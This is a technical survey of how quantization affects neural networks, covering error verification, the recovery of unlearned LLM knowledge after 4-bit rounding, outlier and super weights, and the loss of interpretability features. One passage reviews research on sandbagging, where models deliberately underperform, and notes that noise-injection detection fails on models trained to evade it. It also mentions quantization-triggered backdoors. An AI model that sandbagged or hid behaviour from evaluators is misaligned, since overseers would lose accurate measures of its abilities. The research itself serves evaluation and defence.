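Giacobbe and colleagues used a solver to measure how much a network's outputs could differ between bit widths. Their network had 53 neurons and balanced a pole on a moving cart. They trained it for 8 bits and converted it to other widths. The 8-bit, 9-bit and 10-bit versions all got the top score in simulation, but their outputs could differ by about 0.1. The outputs of the 6-bit and 8-bit versions could differ by 1.1.

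*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) introduced a faster method that tracks the difference between the original network and its quantized copy from layer to layer. This gives a much tighter bound than computing each network's range of outputs separately. For example, if the original's score runs from 1 to 3 over a region and the copy's is always 0.1 higher, the ranges alone would allow a difference of up to 2.1.

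If the tracked bound is too loose to settle the question, QEBVerif turns both networks into an optimization problem that it can solve exactly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result on a tiny network with nine possible inputs, where rounding changes the output by at most 0.067, or 0.044 if only the weights are rounded. Their larger tests used networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits.

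Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, describe each neuron's possible values as a central value plus error terms. Neurons that depend on the same input share a term, so errors that cancel in the network can also cancel in the calculation. They tested the method on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For the two smallest input regions, their more precise version gave bounds 70% to 85% narrower on average than QEBVerif's layer-by-layer method and took 65% to 80% less time. For larger regions, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower. A simpler version was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif's method, and Debbas and colleagues call its bounds competitive.

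These fast methods can prove that a difference is small, but a wide bound doesn't prove that it is large. Verifiers for real-number networks have the same problem. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the leading approach, which starts with a fast approximation and splits the problem into smaller parts only where the approximation is inconclusive. For quantized networks, Debbas and colleagues still describe exact methods as computationally demanding and difficult to scale. The 4,890-neuron network in the QEBVerif tests is the largest in the experiments described here.

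## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is still in the weights

A developer might use unlearning to remove a publisher's books from a language model at the publisher's request. The developer can test the result by asking the model about the books, but if the model fails to answer, the text may still be in its weights. The developer can also round the weights and ask again. Rounding does not use the books, so if the rounded model outputs a passage that the unlearned model did not, the passage must still have been in the weights.

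Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran this test on several unlearning methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Rounding the weights to 4 bits brought back much of the supposedly forgotten text, while rounding to 8 bits changed little.

### Forgetting one set and keeping the rest

The ideal result of unlearning is the model that developers would have got by training without the unwanted texts. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so they train the existing one a little further on two sets of texts, a forget set and a retain set:

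total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss penalizes any remaining knowledge of the unwanted texts, the retain loss penalizes forgetting the other texts, and α sets the relative weight of the two losses.

Zhang and colleagues tested two forget losses. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and keeps making the forget texts less likely, without limit. Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less hard as a text becomes less likely than it was in the original model. The relative strength of the push is 2 / (1 + e^(−βr)), where r is the change in the text's log-probability and β = 0.1. It is 1 at the start and about 0.09 once the log-probability has fallen by 30.

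They ran each method alone and with each of two retain losses, for six methods in total. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain texts. The other keeps the model's predictions on those texts close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

### What came back at 4 bits

The main tests use MUSE, a benchmark with two collections. NEWS divides BBC articles into a forget set and a retain set. BOOKS has the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and pages from a fan wiki as its retain set. Each collection has a target model trained on both sets and a reference model trained only on the retain set. The unlearning methods must remove the forget set from the target model. The target models started as 7-billion-parameter models that had not seen these texts, Llama-2 for NEWS and ICLM for BOOKS.

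The verbatim score measures how closely a model's continuation matches the real text when it is given the start of a forget text. The question scores measure how closely its answers to questions about the forget or retain texts match the correct answers. All scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows the NEWS scores before and after plain rounding to 4 bits.

| Model | Verbatim | Forget questions | Retain questions |
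|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Reference, never saw the forget set | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |
| NPO, KL | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 |

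After rounding, all four unlearned models scored close to the rounded target on the questions, and three also did on verbatim recall. Rounding also improved their answers about the retain texts. It therefore reversed much of the damage unlearning had done to their knowledge of both the retain texts and the texts they were meant to forget.

At 8 bits, the model unlearned with gradient ascent and the KL loss scored 15.3, 29.0 and 24.5, almost the same as without rounding. The choice of 4-bit method made little difference. The same model scored 49.8 on the forget questions with AWQ, 49.3 with GPTQ and 50.9 with plain rounding.

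The BOOKS results were more uneven. With gradient ascent and the KL loss, the verbatim score rose from 13.0 to 75.6. With gradient ascent and retain training it rose only from 0.0 to 17.9, not far above the rounded reference model's 13.6.

Gradient ascent without a retain loss kept all three scores at zero, even at 4 bits, but only because it had destroyed the model. NPO without a retain loss also reduced all three NEWS scores to zero, but rounding raised them to 16.2, 25.4 and 27.9, so zero scores don't show that the knowledge is gone.

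Rounding also restored knowledge from a model's original training. RWKU, another benchmark, tests whether models have unlearned facts about famous people. The model scored 76.4 on questions about these people before unlearning and 27.6 after unlearning with gradient ascent. 4-bit rounding then raised the score to 49.3. After unlearning with NPO, rounding raised the score less, from 36.1 to 42.7.

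### Checking the headline figures

According to the paper's abstract, unlearning methods with a retain loss leave 21% of the knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. These percentages appear to have different denominators. For gradient ascent with the KL loss on BOOKS, the paper reports a rise from 13% to 89%. The 13% is 13.0 divided by the unrounded target model's verbatim score of 99.8, while the 89% is 75.6 divided by the rounded target model's score of 85.3. Dividing both scores by 99.8 would give 13% and 76%.

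Averaging the verbatim and forget-question scores over the four methods and both collections gives 23% before rounding, close to the abstract's 21%. After rounding, the average is 86% of the rounded target's scores but 62% of the unrounded target's. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives 13% and 54% for NEWS, which match the verbatim scores alone when both are divided by the unrounded target's score.

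Zero is also the wrong baseline, because a model that never saw the articles still answers some of the questions. A fairer scale puts the rounded reference model at 0% and the rounded target at 100%. On this scale, the four methods average about 76% after rounding. Before rounding, their average scores were below the reference model's on three of the four measures and slightly above on the fourth. The abstract's figures are therefore somewhat high, but the recovery is large on any of these scales.

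### How rounding can erase an update

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the size of the weight changes. Take the grid from the first section, which runs from −0.30 to 0.45, and suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.11 to 0.12.

| Bits | Step | Code for 0.11 | Code for 0.12 | Restored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 8 | 8 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.0029 | 139 | 143 | 0.109 and 0.121 |

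The change to the weight remains after 8-bit quantization but disappears at 4 bits. If this happens to most weights, the 4-bit copies of the target and unlearned models are nearly identical and contain nearly the same knowledge.

Unlearning changes weights very little because developers use low learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The MUSE benchmark uses a rate of 0.00001, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003. With AdamW, the training algorithm in these experiments, a training step usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. A hundred training steps at 0.00001 would then move it by at most about 0.001, a fiftieth of the 4-bit step in the example. At ten times the learning rate, the limit is about 0.01, a fifth of the 4-bit step.

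Concentrating the update in fewer weights has a similar effect. Moving 100 weights by 0.001 each changes the 4-bit code of only about two of them, whereas moving one weight by 0.10 always changes its code.

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a method called SURE. It raises the learning rate to 0.0001 and updates only the parts of the network where the forget loss has the largest gradients, typically the top 10% or 1%. On BOOKS, with gradient ascent and the KL loss, SURE reduced the 4-bit verbatim score from 75.6 to 16.4. When the whole network was updated, the high learning rate cut the full-precision score on retain questions to below 2 for three of the four methods.

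### Why small updates may not be the whole explanation

A change smaller than the step size can still appear in the rounded copy, so Zhang and colleagues are too strict when they write that a change must exceed it. For example, a move from 0.12 to 0.13 crosses the rounding boundary at 0.125 and changes the 4-bit value from 0.10 to 0.15. If weights are spread evenly between grid values, a change of 0.01 moves one weight in five by a full step of 0.05, so the average change is still 0.01. Rounding therefore preserves a small update on average, but turns it into a few large jumps and adds a lot of noise.

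The target models are a second reason for doubt. MUSE's developers trained them on the forget texts at the same learning rate of 0.00001, for five passes through the data, and Zhang and colleagues also used five passes to unlearn BOOKS. Yet the rounded target still had a verbatim score of 85.3 on BOOKS, against 13.6 for the rounded reference model, so most of what it learned from that training survived rounding to 4 bits. The training also covered the retain set and may have taken more steps, which would have made its weight changes larger. But the learning rate alone can't explain why the original training survived rounding when the unlearning did not.

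Zhang and colleagues infer that the 4-bit copies of the target and unlearned models are similar, but they don't report how many codes differ between them. Counting these would check the inference directly.

Wang and colleagues propose that forgetting is fragile because it works only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights. Near a minimum, moving the weights by a distance d raises the loss by about ½ × F × d², where F is the curvature. With d = 0.05, the loss rises by 0.005 if F is 4 and by 0.5 if F is 400. They argue that the forget loss has much higher curvature than the retain loss, so the same rounding error undoes the forgetting but does little harm to other knowledge.

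### Unlearning methods built to survive rounding

Wang and colleagues designed their method to widen this region. For each weight, they estimate the curvature of the forget and retain losses from the average squared gradient, then divide the forget value by the retain value. They select the 0.1% of weights with the highest ratios. While training on the forget loss, they round every weight-matrix row that contains a selected weight, so the model has to forget even with rounding. They update only the layers that matter much more for forgetting than for retaining.

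On NEWS at 4 bits, using gradient ascent with the KL loss, this method scored 33.0 on the forget questions and 38.9 on the retain questions, while SURE scored 34.6 and 32.5. Both forget scores are slightly below the rounded reference model's 36.0. Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.00001, so forgetting can persist after 4-bit rounding without the higher rate that SURE uses.

Training that imitates the later rounding makes the 4-bit test less informative about what the weights still hold. A model trained to pass this test might still reveal the knowledge under a different disturbance. AWQ and GPTQ round differently, and models trained this way had forget scores of 36.9 with AWQ and 37.9 with GPTQ. These scores are a little higher (worse) than with plain rounding but far below the 49 to 50 of ordinary unlearning.

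*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, with no rounding during training. It changes one weight matrix in each of a few neighbouring layers to push the activations for the unwanted knowledge away from their original values. It then removes the parts of the update that would change the outputs for the retain texts. Suppose the retain texts always give a neuron the inputs (1, 1). Changing its two weights by 0.1 and −0.1 leaves its score the same for these texts, but changes it by 0.1 for the input (1, 0). Real retain texts vary too much for an exact solution, so KUDA allows small changes to their outputs.

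| KUDA on MUSE | Verbatim | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 16 bits | 8.7 | 0.3 | 53.1 |
| NEWS, 8 bits | 9.3 | 0.6 | 53.2 |
| NEWS, 4 bits | 7.9 | 0.4 | 49.1 |
| BOOKS, 16 bits | 0.1 | 26.7 | 62.0 |
| BOOKS, 8 bits | 0.1 | 29.3 | 64.6 |
| BOOKS, 4 bits | 1.6 | 16.7 | 48.0 |

Rounding to 4 bits restored no unlearned knowledge in either collection. Fang and colleagues got a similar result on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 49% and 56% before unlearning. After unlearning with KUDA and 4-bit rounding, they scored between 25% and 28%.

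Unlearning is supposed to make a model behave as if it had never seen the articles, and such a model would score about 33 on the NEWS forget questions. KUDA's model scores near zero, so an outsider could infer what its developers removed from how unusually badly it does on this subject.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) presents MASC, an unlearning method designed mainly to save computation. At each position in a text the model should forget, MASC compares the score of the original next token with the combined scores of the model's top alternatives. Training lowers the original token's score only where it is still too high, and stops when few such positions remain. On BOOKS, MASC took 65 seconds, while the other methods took 290 to 2,648 seconds.

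The stopping rule limits how likely the model is to recite a text. If the original token has a probability of at most ρ in at least a fraction 1 − α of the text's T positions, the probability of the whole text is at most ρ^⌈(1 − α)T⌉. For 20 tokens, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the bound is 0.5^18, or about 1 in 262,000.

This limit holds only for the weights on which MASC checked it, and the main results don't include 4-bit copies. It may not hold in those copies, for two reasons. First, MASC stops as soon as the original tokens have lost enough of their lead, so many of them may be only slightly behind, and rounding easily flips answers with small margins. Second, MASC trains only a small add-on, known as a LoRA adapter, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Rounding can erase this update if the developer merges the adapter into the weights first, but not if the developer rounds only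 the model's own weights and keeps the adapter at 16 bits.

### Forgetting or general damage

A low forget score after rounding could mean that the model has become worse at everything. This could explain why the newer methods appear to resist rounding. It can't explain the recovery that Zhang and colleagues found, because the forget scores rose in that case.

The retain questions help to distinguish general damage from selective forgetting. General damage should lower the retain and forget scores by about the same proportion, while selective forgetting should lower only the forget score. The table compares 4-bit NEWS scores with those of the rounded target. SURE and Wang and colleagues' method both use gradient ascent with the KL loss here.

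| 4-bit model | Forget questions, share of target's score | Retain questions, share of target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, never saw the forget set | 66% | 96% |
| Ordinary unlearning | 94% | 95% |
| SURE | 64% | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues | 61% | 81% |
| KUDA | 1% | 102% |

SURE's two shares are almost equal, so its result on these questions looks the same as general damage. Wang and colleagues' method is more selective, but it still loses about a fifth of the retain score. General damage can't explain KUDA's result.

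A model can be damaged in ways the retain questions don't measure. When Zhang and colleagues combined SURE with gradient ascent and retain training on BOOKS, the 4-bit model scored 46.2 on the retain questions. But it scored zero on TriviaQA, a set of general factual questions, and 0.2 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The unrounded target scored 9.1 and 33.6 on these two tests. SURE had already caused this damage before rounding.

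KUDA's 4-bit BOOKS model scored 37% lower on the forget set and 23% lower on the retain set than its 16-bit version. Rounding lowered the target model's scores by 38% and 25%, so this is about what one would expect from 4 bits. On WMDP, the three models still scored 53% to 65% on MMLU, the general exam questions, after unlearning and 4-bit rounding. Together, the two steps lowered their MMLU scores by 3 to 10 points, much less than their scores on the hazardous questions.

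These results are good evidence that KUDA's forgetting is selective and survives 4-bit quantization. However, they come from the method's own developers, and knowledge that rounding fails to recover may still be in the weights. Prompts can also recover some unlearned knowledge. Fang and colleagues tried prompting the model to focus on specific key words in a question. This sharply raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU, an older method, but the KUDA model's accuracy stayed below the reference model's.

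### Would random noise do the same?

Researchers have also added random noise to weights to look for abilities a model doesn't show. A model may underperform on a test of dangerous skills because of its instructions or training, which researchers call sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2024) reported that adding noise could expose sandbagging. Noise normally lowers a model's test scores, but it raised the scores of sandbagging models, presumably because it disrupted the underperformance before it disrupted the skill.

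Later evidence is less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Noise did not reliably expose these models. A method that detects simple sandbagging may fail on a model trained to avoid detection.

An unlearned model may resemble a sandbagging one, with the knowledge intact and a small change on top that suppresses it. A matched-noise control, which Khan and T used to study error detection, would show whether noise restores the knowledge as rounding does, and would help decide between the two explanations of the recovery.

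If rounding erases the unlearning update, the rounding error points in the opposite direction to the update. In the example, unlearning moved the weight up from 0.11 to 0.12, and rounding moved it back down to 0.10. Random noise of the same size would push the weight up as often as down, so it should restore little of the knowledge. If forgetting instead depends on the weights staying in a narrow region, any disturbance of that size should restore the knowledge.

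Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report this control. Wang and colleagues came closest when they shifted the weights of an unlearned NEWS model in two random directions and plotted the losses. The forget loss rose much more steeply than the retain loss, as the narrow-region explanation predicts. But they did not match the shifts to the size of the rounding error or test whether the model could reproduce the articles again.

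A proper test would use several noisy copies, because single draws gave very different results in the experiments by Khan and T. It would report the forget and retain scores of each copy, and of the target and reference models under the same noise. If only rounding restored the knowledge, that would support the erased-update explanation for an ordinary unlearned model. With a model from an untrusted source, the test would also need to rule out that the difference between precisions could have been planted, since models can be trained to behave differently only after quantization.

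## Which internal features and explanations survive rounding

The unlearning tests measure only a model's output. Researchers can also record a network's activations before and after rounding to see which ones change. The network may not depend on an activation that changes a lot while the answers stay the same, but if the answers get much worse when a few activations lose precision, it probably depends on those.

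Researchers need a further test before concluding that a feature survives rounding or that it doesn't. A feature that seems to survive may be lost on inputs they didn't try, and one that seems to be lost may have disappeared only because a single very large number made the rounding of all the others less accurate.

### Outlier features

The best-known case began as an engineering problem. In 2022, ordinary 8-bit methods worked on language models with a few billion parameters but broke down on larger ones. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) rounded both weights and activations and measured perplexity:

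| Parameters | 32 bits | Plain 8-bit rounding | 8 bits, outliers kept at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

After plain rounding, the largest model did worse than a model a tenth its size. The smallest model also did badly, but finer grids with an adjustable zero point were enough to fix its problem.

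For each token, a layer outputs a long list of activations, and each position in the list is a feature dimension. Dettmers and colleagues found that a few dimensions held values up to 20 times as large as the rest. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 of these outliers across all layers, but they occurred in only six dimensions.

Plain 8-bit rounding here uses a grid with 127 steps on each side of zero, and the largest value sets the range. If the largest activation is 3, the step is 3/127, or 0.024. If one activation is 60, the step becomes 0.47, and every value below 0.24 in magnitude rounds to zero. Giving each token its own grid doesn't solve the problem, because most tokens have outliers in the same few dimensions. Dettmers and colleagues instead multiplied the outlier dimensions at 16 bits and the rest, more than 99.9% of the values,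 at 8 bits.

The failure of plain rounding shows that outliers damage the other values, but not that the network needs the outliers themselves. To test whether it does, Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions, at most seven, to zero. Perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, and the average attention weight on the most-attended token fell from about 40% to about 20%. Setting seven random dimensions to zero raised perplexity by only 0.1%. With this control, the experiment is much stronger evidence that the network needs the outliers than a comparison of rounded models alone.

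The outliers seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. The increase was smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of parameter count, so outliers may depend more on how well a model predicts text than on its size.

### Single weights that a model can't lose

Yu and colleagues later traced such activation outliers to individual weights, which they named super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the weights on Yu and colleagues' list to zero in five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all of them. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a multiple-choice test can greatly understate the damage to a network.

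These weights matter for nearly any text. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 Wikipedia passages that Subramanian and colleagues tried. The next most consistent position did so in 63% of them.

Removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect in five other models. The paper concludes that super weights don't have this effect in every language model. But those five models may have critical weights that are not the largest, so the test mainly shows that size is a poor way to find them.

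A critical weight may also survive rounding better than its neighbours. If it is the largest weight in its group and the grid runs from minimum to maximum, it lies exactly on a grid value, like the 0.45 in the first section's example. The rounding error then falls on the other weights. If the engineer clips the range to reduce the error in those weights, the critical weight shrinks. Whether a model collapses after rounding can therefore depend on the choice of range as much as on the number of bits.

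Such weights do not necessarily store knowledge by themselves. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%.

### Weak signals and broken computation

With 2-bit weights, nearly every answer flips, so counting flips can't show whether 2-bit and 4-bit copies have the same problem. To find out, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the copies' internals in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*. They used GPTQ to round the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and three other models of similar size, then tested them on factual prompts such as "The capital of [country] is".

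Llama-3.1-8B completed 7,777 of these prompts correctly at full precision. The 4-bit copy got 2,116 (27%) of them wrong, and the 2-bit copy failed on essentially all of them. The other three models lost about 12% at 4 bits.

Zhou and colleagues used several methods to trace the failures:

- The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.
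- Activation patching copies an activation from the full-precision model into the same place in the rounded one. If the right answer returns, the later layers can still use that information.
- Zeroing sets an activation to zero to see whether the answer depends on it.

They also compared neurons. Many neurons in these models have a gate, an internal value whose sign largely determines whether the neuron is active.

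| Test | 4-bit copy, on facts it lost | 2-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer | Usually in the top five | In the thousands |
| Logit lens | Right answer emerges in middle and late layers, but weakly | Right answer near zero in every layer |
| Patching the name of the subject | Restores much of the right answer's probability | Hardly any effect |
| Zeroing | Same critical positions as at full precision | No clear critical positions |
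| Gates with the wrong sign | Few | Over 30% |
| Similarity of neuron layers' output to the original, where 1 is the same direction | About 0.8 | Near 0 |

Zhou and colleagues call the 4-bit failure signal degradation. The computation still follows the original path, but the signal for the right answer ends up too weak to be chosen. They call the 2-bit failure computation collapse, because the layers no longer process even good input properly. When they kept the early layers at 4 or 8 bits, the activations stayed close to the original model's until they reached the 2-bit layers, where the similarity collapsed.

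Damage to the first layers was just as serious. With only the first layer at 2 bits and all the others at 16, Llama-3.1-8B completed 65% of the prompts that the 4-bit copy had got right. This fell to 42% with the first two layers at 2 bits, and to 2.5% with the first six.

They subtract the original activations from the rounded ones and find that the 2-bit error lies mostly in the same directions as the original signal. This is weaker evidence than it seems for their inference that the error specifically damages the model's main features. If the rounded activations no longer resemble the original ones, the difference between them must contain the original signal with its sign reversed, so the error would lie in those directions whatever caused the mismatch.

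The repairs test the distinction more usefully. For Llama and Mistral, where the early layers are the most sensitive, Zhou and colleagues kept the first two layers at 8 bits. For Qwen and Gemma, they protected weight groups with extreme values. They then found the layer whose prediction was most confident and amplified its contribution to the output. The table shows the share of lost facts that each 4-bit copy recovered.

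| Model | Protection only | Protection and amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34% | 64% |

Neither this protection nor a more advanced method of correcting rounding error fixed the 2-bit models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that those models need further training.

The recovery figures look better than a normal accuracy score would, because they cover only facts that the 4-bit copy had got wrong and leave out right answers that the repair may have made wrong. The best amplification factor ranged from 2 to 9, so it would need tuning for each model. Still, the contrast with 2 bits is large enough to support the idea that there are two kinds of failure.

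Zhou and colleagues don't tie either failure to a fixed bit width. A better 2-bit method might only weaken the signal, and a bad conversion at higher precision might break the computation. They rounded only weights, and their main tests cover short factual answers, not long chains of reasoning.

### Features that blur

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for more meaningful units in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features each respond to a single recognisable concept. Researchers use the features to audit and steer models, usually at full precision.

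In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) checked whether the same features remain after plain rounding in two models, Gemma-2-2B and the very small research model Pythia-70M. For each model, Duan ran the original and the rounded copies on the same text and fed their activations to the same fixed autoencoder. The comparison covered features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, 5,688 for Pythia and 7,144 for Gemma.

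Duan counts a feature as surviving if the correlation between its activations before and after rounding is above 0.9, as degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged if it is below 0.5.

| Bits | Pythia, perplexity | Pythia, features surviving | Gemma, perplexity | Gemma, features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
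| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of its features no longer met the threshold. At 6 bits, about half no longer met it, but perplexity rose by only 4%.

Rounding degraded most of these failed features without destroying them. At 6 bits, none of Gemma's features fell below 0.5. The share that survives also depends heavily on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with one of 0.95.

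The perplexity evidence in this comparison is weaker. Gemma's perplexity was 459 before any rounding, partly because Duan cut the text into short blocks. With a longer context it was still 46, whereas Subramanian and colleagues measured 9.59 for OLMo-7B on the same collection of Wikipedia text. The models divide text into tokens differently, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but Gemma was clearly doing badly on this test even before rounding. With the longer context, rounding to 6 bits also lowered perplexity by 3.5% instead of raising it by 4%. The Gemma result may therefore reflect an unreliable perplexity test more than a general difference in how rounding affects perplexity and features. In Pythia, perplexity had risen by 15% by the time a similar share of features had failed.

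Weakly active features go first because rounding adds error to every feature, and a small signal is easier to drown out. If the error is independent of the feature's activation, the correlation is:

correlation = σ / √(σ² + ε²)

Let σ be the standard deviation of a feature's activation and ε that of the rounding error. With ε = 1, a feature with σ = 5 survives, because its activations before and after rounding have a correlation of 0.98. A feature with σ = 1 has a correlation of only 0.71 and doesn't survive. To keep the correlation above 0.9, σ must be at least about twice ε.

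Duan's results fit this account. At 6 bits, 5% of Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. For Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%. A simple model using only full-precision statistics predicted which features would survive, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma.

Rare features were no more fragile than common ones once Duan took their strength into account. A feature can be rare and still produce a strong signal when it appears. The pruned X-ray classifiers, by contrast, lost rare diseases first.

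Most of the features that fail under rounding also fail under pruning. Duan pruned each model until its perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit copy. Of the features that failed under either method, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed under both. Random noise would probably break many of the same features, just as it flipped many of the same answers, but Duan did not test this.

### Neurons that hardly change

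Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that quantization had little effect on the number of dead neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of several language models. They called a neuron dead if its activation stayed near zero on every input. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 and 23.43% at 4. The other models showed equally little change.

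They also counted salient neurons, those with at least one attribution score above 80% of the highest score in their layer. An attribution score estimates how much a neuron contributed to an answer.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
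| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that smaller models spread their decisions over more neurons after rounding, while larger ones use fewer. Five models and one set of yes-or-no questions are too little to establish this, and Llama-2-7B doesn't fit the pattern. In the two smallest models, 8-bit rounding changed the number of neurons used more than 4-bit rounding did, so some of the variation is probably noise.

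Quantization's effect on redundancy was just as inconsistent. At 4 bits, the number of neuron pairs with a correlation above 0.8 fell from about 907,000 to 782,000 in Phi-2 but rose from about 21,600 to 23,300 in Llama-2-7B.

The number of salient neurons can stay the same after rounding even if the neurons themselves are all different, just as accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Comparing the original network's salient neurons with the rounded copy's, neuron by neuron, would be a better test of whether the same ones remain salient.

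### Explanations of image classifiers

Users of image classifiers often want to see which parts of a picture led to an answer. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compares such explanations before and after rounding the weights of five classifiers. The tasks were telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles.

The heat maps came from two methods, Grad-CAM and LIME. Grad-CAM uses gradients in a late layer to mark the areas that raise the score of a class. LIME makes many altered versions of the picture and fits a simple model to the network's responses. The table gives the average correlation between the heat maps of the quantized and full-precision networks.

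| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Rabbi and colleagues report only a marginal loss of accuracy, so by this measure EfficientNet-B0 mostly makes the same predictions after rounding but bases them on different parts of the image. But LIME alters pictures at random, so two runs on the same network can produce different maps. DenseNet161's scores show that the method can be very repeatable. A second run on the unrounded EfficientNet-B0 would show whether it is also repeatable for that network.

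Another test makes the change look less serious. Rabbi and colleagues removed the areas that a heat map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell, then added them back to a blurred picture and measured how far it rose. The difference between the two results is larger when the map identifies areas that affect the answer. For EfficientNet-B0 with Grad-CAM, it was 0.24 at full precision and 0.29 at 4 bits. By this measure, the 4-bit network's map was at least as good a guide to that network as the full-precision network's map was to its own. The two maps may highlight different parts of an object, such as a bicycle, that are each enough to recognise it.

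For pictures that a network classified correctly only before rounding, the Grad-CAM maps from before and after rounding to 8 bits had average correlations ranging from −0.63 to −0.05. The paper concludes that the rounded network used other parts of the picture. In a two-class task, however, evidence for one class is evidence against the other. If each map explains the class that its own network chose, the two maps explain opposite answers, which could make the correlation negative even if both networks used the same areas.

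### Precision leaves a fingerprint

Even very mild rounding detectably changes a model's internal activations. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, gave the same prompts to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to identify which version produced them.

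Before the first rounded layer, the probe was right a third of the time, no better than chance. Just after that layer, it was right nearly 100% of the time, and its accuracy stayed above 80% to the end of the network. The direction of the activations carried the information, since their overall size alone gave at most about 60% accuracy.

A likely reason is that the rounding errors in the weights are the same for every input. In the first section's example, 4-bit rounding raised the second weight by 0.02 and lowered the third by 0.02, so it always shifts the score by 0.02 times the difference between the second and third inputs. Across thousands of activations, these small, regular shifts can form a pattern that a probe easily learns.

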